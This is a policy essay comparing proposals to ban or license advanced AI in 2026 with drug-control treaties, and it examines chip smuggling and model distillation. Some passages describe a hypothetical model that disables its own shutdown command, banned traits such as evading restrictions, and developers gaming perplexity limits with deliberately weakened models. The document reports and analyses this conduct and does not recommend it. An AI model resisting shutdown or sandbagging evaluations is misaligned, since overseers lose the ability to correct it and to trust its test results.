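Membership would not give a country access to the research. The laboratory would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and monitor their private lives. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and former staff could not work on similar projects elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this conflicts with open membership, and suggest that many countries join the ban while few take part in the most advanced work. A small country would give up its right to build advanced AI in return for a promise about the results. At the 1931 drug conference, most delegates refused a similar bargain,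 which would have left manufacture to the countries that already had factories. MAGIC improves on the 1931 plan because members would at least own the monopoly together.

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) gives the laboratory several more jobs. It would set and update the threshold above which everyone else must stop. It would certify the national regulators that supervise companies in a middle band, where developers must present positive evidence that their models are safe. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for quickly halting dangerous training or withdrawing a model from use.

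This makes the only licence holder its own regulator. If MAGIC's scientists wanted to train a model ten times larger than their last, and some of them thought the evidence of safety was weak, people in the same organisation would make the decision. No outside laboratory would have the computing power to check their results. World leaders would also have to agree, but they would depend on MAGIC for advice. The Single Convention has a similar but smaller gap, since state drug factories need no licence. A separate inspectorate with its own staff and computers would reduce the problem, but weights could leak from there too.

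The test of safety is another weakness. Miotti acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to show positively that an advanced system is safe. If MAGIC applied its rule honestly, it might never get past its first models. It would then be, in practice, a moratorium combined with a research institute, which may still be worth having. But if governments grew impatient, the laboratory would be under pressure to accept weaker evidence.

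The 2023 paper also acknowledges that many groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety than one, so it suggests a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. It warns that methods for getting more out of small models could be dangerous if they leaked, because others could apply them to large ones.

Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a compute-cap treaty in the same year. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and make states regulate those above 10²¹. States would meet every year in Geneva to review the cap. The treaty goes further than MIRI's draft in one respect, because it bans possessing and using models above the cap as well as training them. It would come into force once two states ratified it, but it only commits them to negotiate in good faith over an international agency to do the research. Until they agreed on one, nobody could lawfully work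 above the cap. The agency could later lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

### From one laboratory to licences and a ban

Miotti later founded ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and its proposals have moved away from the single laboratory. *A Narrow Path*, its plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, has three phases. The first, Safety, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, mostly through national laws. The second, Stability, creates international institutions that keep the system from collapsing, including a joint research project called GUARD. Scientists would not lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control until the third phase, Flourishing.

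In the first phase, national regulators would license the training of models above a certain size and ban some activities outright, such as using AI to improve other AI. When the authors posted a summary online, they defended that ban as narrow because it covers only "found systems", meaning AI that developers produce through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. A reader objected that this describes nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT. The objection is sound, because a licensing system with such a broad ban would leave licence holders little to do.

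ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for governments, describes the licences in more detail. A developer needs a training licence for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A data centre needs a compute licence if it can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, about the power of 100 H100s. A company that builds on a licensed model needs an application licence, which is automatic if the company does not make the model much more capable. Superintelligence stays illegal even for licence holders.

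This is much looser than the 2023 plan. Private companies could train models ten times larger than the old limit, above which only MAGIC was to train models. A data centre just below the compute threshold, running at 50% utilisation, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight months without a licence, although it would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵. The brief does not explain the change. ControlAI may have raised the threshold because ordinary commercial models had exceeded the old one, and a national regulator that banned them would have had little political support.

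By June 2026, Miotti was calling an international prohibition on superintelligence "the only solution". The article argues that no technical method is in sight for controlling AI much more capable than people, and that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. It does not mention an international laboratory, but this is weak evidence that Miotti has given up the idea, since a short article for general readers has little room for institutional design. It is no evidence of what Hausenloy or Dennis now think. Still, the emphasis has changed a good deal since the 2023 paper, whose stated aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship".

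The idea of an international project has other supporters. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out its advantages and drawbacks and drafts a treaty in plain English. The author calls the note a work in progress and does not plan to continue it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty, in which a compute threshold triggers requirements for developers.

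### Whether to allow any exception above the line

Scher and colleagues reject both licensing and a joint project because nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Licensing can restrict the work to careful people, but they may still fail without a method for alignment. The harm might also be permanent. If a country imports too much morphine, the INCB can deduct the excess from the next year's supply, but no such correction would be possible after a laboratory lost control of a superintelligence.

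This argument counts against MAGIC's plan to build steadily more capable general systems, and against the open-ended category in MIRI's draft for other activities that the Director-General deems safe. It does not count against every exception in the draft. Article I bans superintelligence without exception, and Article IV(4) relaxes only the FLOP limit used as a proxy for it. A large driving model, for example, can exceed that limit and still be far from superintelligence.

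Supporters of exceptions answer that a ban without them would give up too much and win too few allies. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement forgoes beneficial AI. Some governments also see advanced AI as a necessity. Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models and that doing so is essential to those countries' sovereignty, prosperity and security. A government that believed this would be reluctant to sign a treaty that closed off advanced AI altogether, whereas MAGIC would offer it a share in the results.

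Public support may depend less on exceptions. In a British poll that the campaign group ControlAI commissioned in 2023, 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. The poll does not show how many would still agree if a ban delayed new medicines, but a ban on large general models need not delay many of them. The MAGIC paper says narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, would be unaffected. MIRI's draft lets developers train narrow systems freely below 10²² FLOP and with approval from there up to the ban threshold. It also allows exemptions for medical models above that threshold.

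The loss to safety research is more serious. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only after certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. Researchers may not be able to build that record if they can study only old models. Another possible condition is a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution, which sounds much like MAGIC. The two designs therefore differ mainly in when such a laboratory should open.

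The later date seems wiser, because nobody yet knows how to apply the safety test under which MAGIC would start work. In the meantime, the technical body could use Article IV(4) much like the exception in UN Schedule IV for research on prohibited drugs, except that an international body would supervise the work instead of the state that wants it done. The technical body could begin by authorising experiments on existing models, including some retraining above 10²³ FLOP, and compare researchers' predictions with what each model did. Training a larger general model could wait until those predictions were reliably right.

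## Ban and licensing proposals in the United States in 2026

In 2026 American legislators, officials and AI companies began to decide what to forbid and what to permit, much as researchers and campaigners had in the treaty drafts. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By then the Trump administration was reviewing some new models before their release. It called the arrangement voluntary, though critics described it as licensing.

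### What the bill would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes its two-part definition of superintelligence. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

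The first part is much broader than the usual meaning of the word, because a system only has to *match* people, and only across a broad range of tasks. A model that writes software, drafts contracts and solves mathematical problems as well as a competent professional arguably already meets it. The second part resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty and would be just as hard to apply in advance.

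The words "easily be modified" work like the convertibility test that keeps coca leaf in UN Schedule I. They would cover a model because of what others could turn it into. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so a company might break the law by publishing the weights of a fairly harmless model. A court would have to decide how much further training counts as an easy modification.

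The bill also bans systems with traits that it treats as possible steps towards superintelligence. It lists six of these "precursor" traits, according to a November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

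This is harsher than the 1988 drug convention, which controls trade in precursor chemicals but does not ban them, because they have many lawful uses. The ability to speed up AI research also has lawful uses, such as finding faults in a model, but the bill would ban any system with enough of it.

Development of other advanced AI would pause until the new department was running, with rules and a process for reviewing models in place. The bill therefore combines a permanent ban on one group of systems with something close to approval regulation for the rest.

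The length of the pause would depend on how fast the government could set up a department. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department understaffed, or end it quickly by accepting weak rules. If courts interpreted the six traits broadly, the department could approve few of the most capable models, because a model with any of the traits would be ineligible.

A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could be guilty without intending to produce a banned trait.

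### Whether anyone could study a banned model

Neither the sponsors' summary nor Reason's account of the bill mentions an exception for research. A summary could omit a narrow exception, but the sponsors would probably have mentioned one for safety work. The nearest equivalent is the department's duty to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

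Suppose a laboratory tests a partly trained model and finds that it disables its own shutdown command. To remove the trait, engineers would have to run the model, look for the cause, retrain it and test it again, perhaps for months. The laboratory would possess a banned system throughout that time. The department's supervision presumably makes this lawful, because otherwise no laboratory could legally remove such a trait.

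But that permission would end once the trait was gone. The laboratory could not keep a copy of the original model to study how the trait arose or to check whether a new test would detect it. By contrast, a state that prohibits a drug in UN Schedule IV, the treaty's strictest schedule, may still allow the amounts needed for research. If the bill has no similar exception, it is stricter than that schedule.

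A ban on possession could also discourage testing, since a developer that finds a banned trait in its model has produced evidence against itself. The recklessness standard reduces this problem, because a developer that suspected a trait and avoided testing for it might also be liable. Congress could reduce it further by protecting developers that report a trait promptly and by licensing a few secure laboratories to keep models with banned traits.

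The British bill, as Stan describes it, covers developing, deploying and operating superintelligence but not possessing it, so a British laboratory might be able to store a banned model. This would be of limited use to researchers, who generally need to run a model to study it.

### Models that already have the traits

The main objection to the American bill is that it would ban AI already in use. When Sanders and Casar announced it, they said today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason concludes from the sponsors' description that the bill would outlaw the models leading laboratories are developing now.

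Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason argues that a system that can *automate* research is banned whatever its effect on speed, so the debatable question of whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research hardly matters.

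The objection is strong for the hacking trait. It is less certain for research, because "automate the process" could mean doing all of the work or only some of it, and people still direct much of it. A defendant could reasonably argue that it means all of the work, but a law that carries 20 years in prison should make clear which meaning applies.

The sponsors seem to intend the bill to cover existing models, which are in effect their reason for proposing it. In the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar said that AI had gone in four years from the first ChatGPT to models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and that Congress should ban such systems immediately.

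This answers the charge of careless drafting, but a hospital or bank that runs an advanced model on its own computers possesses it, and so could be breaking the law from the first day unless Congress gave it time to comply. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by letting people keep running existing models.

In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, until "we have better control on the situation". He thought some Republicans might support it. Its drafters would first have to define the term, because S. 5493 uses it only once and does not define it. The larger bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

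### The federal review of new models

The administration's arrangement rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it and so become "covered frontier models", a term the order does not publicly define. The government asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order has no public criteria for choosing these partners.

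None of this is formally compulsory, and the order expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully impose such a requirement without a new law or an existing statutory power, and the order invokes no such power. The publication predicted that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

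Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different law to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Americans also lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

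On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government decided who could use the model and when the public could have it. It also describes the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

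The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but others reached the same view earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, also called the arrangement an involuntary preapproval regime. The evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear is circumstantial. It had other reasons to cooperate, including concern about cyberattacks and a wish for government contracts. But it said publicly that it had planned an open launch and changed course because officials asked it to, two weeks after they had removed a competitor's product from the market.

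The threat is unlikely to survive in court. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls this a strained fit for an AI model. A user who might one day ask for something dangerous has only potential access to an answer that does not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access does not count as release. Commerce might instead have listed the models as controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the office rescinded in May 2025.

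A company could therefore probably win a lawsuit, but it might lose months of sales in the meantime. The risk of that loss makes the arrangement more binding than its legal basis alone would, at least for a company with an expensive new model to sell.

In August, officials finalised a framework to carry out the order but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare on 13 October, noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent assessments.

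The secrecy matters because a developer cannot tell whether officials are treating it the same as its competitors. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it worries that a president could delay one company's model and approve a rival's, or give one political party's committee early access as a trusted partner and refuse the other's. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure and court review.

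The Federation of American Scientists worries more about mistakes, since the NSA sets the standard and applies it with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. The centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the national standards institute, NIST, would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because many work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

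Whether or not the arrangement counts as licensing, it is closest to approval regulation and is not a ban with licensed exceptions. No class of AI is banned for everyone, and a company is free to train a model and use it internally because the review begins when the company wants to release it. One difference from drug approval is that the FDA tells drug companies what evidence it wants, whereas AI developers face a classified test and an unpublished framework.

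On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it and that its safety commitments are voluntary. They add that "super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord therefore has little in common with the Sanders bill, although both use the term.

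### Proposals to grade AI by hazard or ability

Three other proposals from November 2026 would make the rules stricter as AI becomes more dangerous or capable. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy paper, proposes a federal hazard scale. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on a series of limits, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get".

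| Proposal | What the rules depend on | Who judges | What earns permission | Any tier closed to everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard scale | Danger from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | Federal agencies set the levels; federal examiners check safeguards | Safeguards that match the level | No |
| Amodei's principles | Mainly whether a frontier model will help to build the next one | Auditors and evaluators inside the company | Risk assessment, testing and a waiting period | No |
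| OpenAI's limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | Laboratories would agree the limits | Adequate safeguards before passing each limit | Only until developers show the safeguards |

The hazard scale copies two existing systems, the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels, which set the protection needed in laboratories that handle germs. Scientists can study the Ebola virus, for example, only in a sealed laboratory of the highest level. Similarly, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might need much stronger protection against theft than one that could not. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish the AI levels within six months.

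Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks, with full access to models still in development. This would catch problems that a review just before release would miss. The paper specifies civil penalties for defence contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warnings. It does not describe a power to stop the work, so it is less clear what an examiner could do about a commercial developer that disclosed everything but had inadequate safeguards.

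The scale also assumes that a suitable safeguard exists for every level. That is reasonable for theft, which locks and guards can prevent, but less so for loss of control, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model will behave safely. The top level would need a rule that work must stop until someone finds an adequate safeguard, and the paper does not include such a rule.

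Amodei's position became stricter during 2026. In June he wanted the government to require tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own dominance. By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

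The November essay has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The speed limit is the most specific principle. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

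The difference between 14 days and 90 is large. If each new model could build its successor instantly, the wait alone would set the number of generations in a year:

*365 ÷ 14 ≈ 26 generations*

*365 ÷ 60 ≈ 6 generations*

*365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4 generations*

Training takes time, so the real numbers would be lower. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last, and four large improvements could be more dangerous than 26 small ones. The wait is useful mainly because it gives evaluators time to find a fault before a model can pass it on. Fourteen days seems short for that, especially if the evaluators then have to persuade the company to act.

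The Sanders bill would ban any model able to automate AI research, even for use inside the company that built it. Amodei's law would let the company use such a model after waiting at most three months. This keeps more of the benefits, including help with safety research, but it depends on tests good enough to show when a company should wait longer.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Under their proposal, developers could not pass a limit until they showed adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. This resembles a series of bans, each lifted when a condition is met. But the agreement would be between laboratories, which compete with each other and would also be the ones seeking permission. Someone outside the laboratories would have to judge the safeguards. Otherwise, each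 company would have reason to accept weak evidence from the others so that they would accept weak evidence from it.

The limits also need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and it does better when it gives the actual word a high probability. Suppose a three-word passage, in which the model gave the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is:

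*(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4*

On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Unlike a FLOP threshold, this limit would not loosen as developers learned to train the same model with less computing power.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

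That last objection is the most serious. A developer close to the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and use the computing power to train it on rewarded tasks in software or research instead. The model would become more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, while its perplexity stayed within the permitted range. Methamphetamine makers similarly switched to P2P when governments restricted ephedrine.

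Gaming would be easier to deal with. A company might submit a version of its model it had deliberately made worse at predicting the test passages, but inspectors with access to the weights and training records could look for this. They could also keep the passages secret. Because models divide text into units of different sizes, inspectors could count errors per character.

Perplexity could still be useful alongside direct tests of hacking, biological knowledge and AI research. A model would reach the limit if it did so on any one measure, which would make it harder for developers to avoid the limit by changing how they train models. An outside body should choose the tests, because the two companies are rivals and each could gain from a measure that makes its own models look further from the limit.

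## Diversion from lawful AI channels: chips, access and model weights

No country has yet banned advanced AI, but the United States already limits who may buy the best chips, and AI companies limit who may use their models and hold the weights. People have evaded all of these limits, and those cases give a rough idea of what would be diverted from a licensing system for AI.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues them, used to refuse applications by default. In January 2026 it began to consider applications for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent American tester must check the chips. The Chinese buyer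 must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips over the internet, according to another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026). IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the change could permit exports of up to a million chips.

A black market supplies the more powerful chips that stayed off limits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

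The researchers combined two estimates to reach their total. For the first, they added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to about 530,000 by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker, which gave about 700,000.

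The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which is largely a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. One involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could count only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

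Earlier estimates were lower, but the ranges overlap widely.

| H100-equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk, a newsletter, started from the estimate by the think tank CNAS, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting sellers. Sellers are easy to find, however. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so no importing government checks the American records against its own, as one would for a shipment of morphine.

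### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the final user. Many were assembled in the United States, then shipped to Taiwan and on to the buyer, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers took this route in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

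They also say the group put thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse for Super Micro's auditors to count, and later used some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Drug traffickers once used forged import papers in a similar way. The same deception could work against MIRI's draft treaty, which relies on inspectors at declared chip sites, if those inspectors only count boxes.

Ting-Wei Sun, a Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. They include conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and a third man has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant.

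Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, $510 million of servers would match about 29,000. If someone ran them together at half their capacity, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban line in MIRI's draft, in less than a day:

*10²⁴ ÷ (29,000 × 0.5 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 70,000 seconds, or 19 hours*

Much smaller diversion would also matter. In another of Epoch AI's cases, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Those chips are under 0.3% of the estimated total, but they could complete the same run in about two weeks.

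Officials are slow to notice such losses. The alleged purchases began in 2024, the audit with the dummy servers was in August 2025, and the charges came in March 2026, although BIS had stopped shipments to the buyer some time earlier. The United States cannot take chips back from China, but ending the supply would slowly undo part of the damage as those chips age and newer ones overtake them.

Fines probably deter less than their total suggests. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling chip technology to China. Most of that came from two cases involving chipmaking equipment and design software, not AI chips.

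### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company could also use advanced chips without importing them. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A laboratory in Beijing could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include chips rented this way.

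Some companies bought chips through foreign subsidiaries instead. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that sales to Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever the buyer is located, and said this had been the rule since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told investingLive (2026) that such purchases had very likely happened on a large scale. The guidance let data centres keep running the chips they already had. In November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

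BIS (2026) says its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the main provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies.

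The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed, as are recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

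At half capacity, 760 H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but more than 80 years to reach 10²⁷. The threshold is therefore reasonable for a rule aimed at the largest models, but far too high to enforce a ban line like MIRI's. BIS adds together the chips in linked data centres, but a customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. Somebody would have to combine the companies' records to notice this, as the INCB does when several countries export morphine to the same buyer.

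Access to these chips matters to Chinese developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures.

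Remote access is easier to reverse than smuggling because the data centre's operator can close the account, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained. The operator can also see how many chips a customer rents, but not necessarily who is behind a shell company. Nvidia had begun to tighten its own rules before November. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the company told its cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, while the black-market price of one rack of its B300 chips rose to $2.8 million.

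### Chips that report their location

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must come from a chip within 400 kilometres of the server.

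Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chips are in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. If the chips were actually in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, no reply could arrive in less than 26 milliseconds. The owner could delay a reply to make a chip look further away but could not speed it up. A dummy server could reply only if somebody had extracted the key from a real chip.

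Such a check could cut the time it takes to notice a missing chip from months to days. It would not recover the chip, and it would not address remote rental because it could not show who was using the chip. Nvidia has objected to compulsory kill switches and backdoors because hackers might exploit them. That is a good argument against letting a government disable chips remotely, but a weaker one against a signed reply that only confirms a location. Chinese buyers may still distrust any chip that reports to an American server. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible backdoors in its H20 chip.

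### Distillation by paying customers

Even if a company sells access to a model without releasing the weights, a competitor can learn from the model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, saves the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about customers who distill a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms.

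In February 2026 Anthropic said that about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with its Claude models, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site. Anthropic's post, "Detecting and preventing distillation attacks", attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese developers. At about the same time, OpenAI told a House committee that people connected with DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions.

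Anthropic's totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a month. Splitting the work among thousands of accounts hides it, much as a pharmacy could hide large opioid orders by using several distributors. Anthropic said it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, so detection can be quick. But a developer can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop.

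In a 2025 *Nature* article about its R1 model, DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation by saying that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its training data contained some text written by OpenAI's models. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a column in a state-owned newspaper, attributed the American demands to fear of competition.

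That motive is real. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic urged tighter export controls in July while saying that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals catch up quickly. Still, the account figures are specific enough to take seriously as evidence that somebody collected answers in bulk. They are much weaker evidence of how much the rivals' models gained, because the rivals also have capable researchers and their own data.

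No one has shown how many exchanges it takes to copy a dangerous ability. The number probably depends on the ability and on how good the copying model already is. A distilled model may also lack the original's safeguards, in which case a licence requiring them would not protect against the copy. Distillation can also make up for a shortage of chips, and Reuters reported that its spread could undercut American chip controls (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

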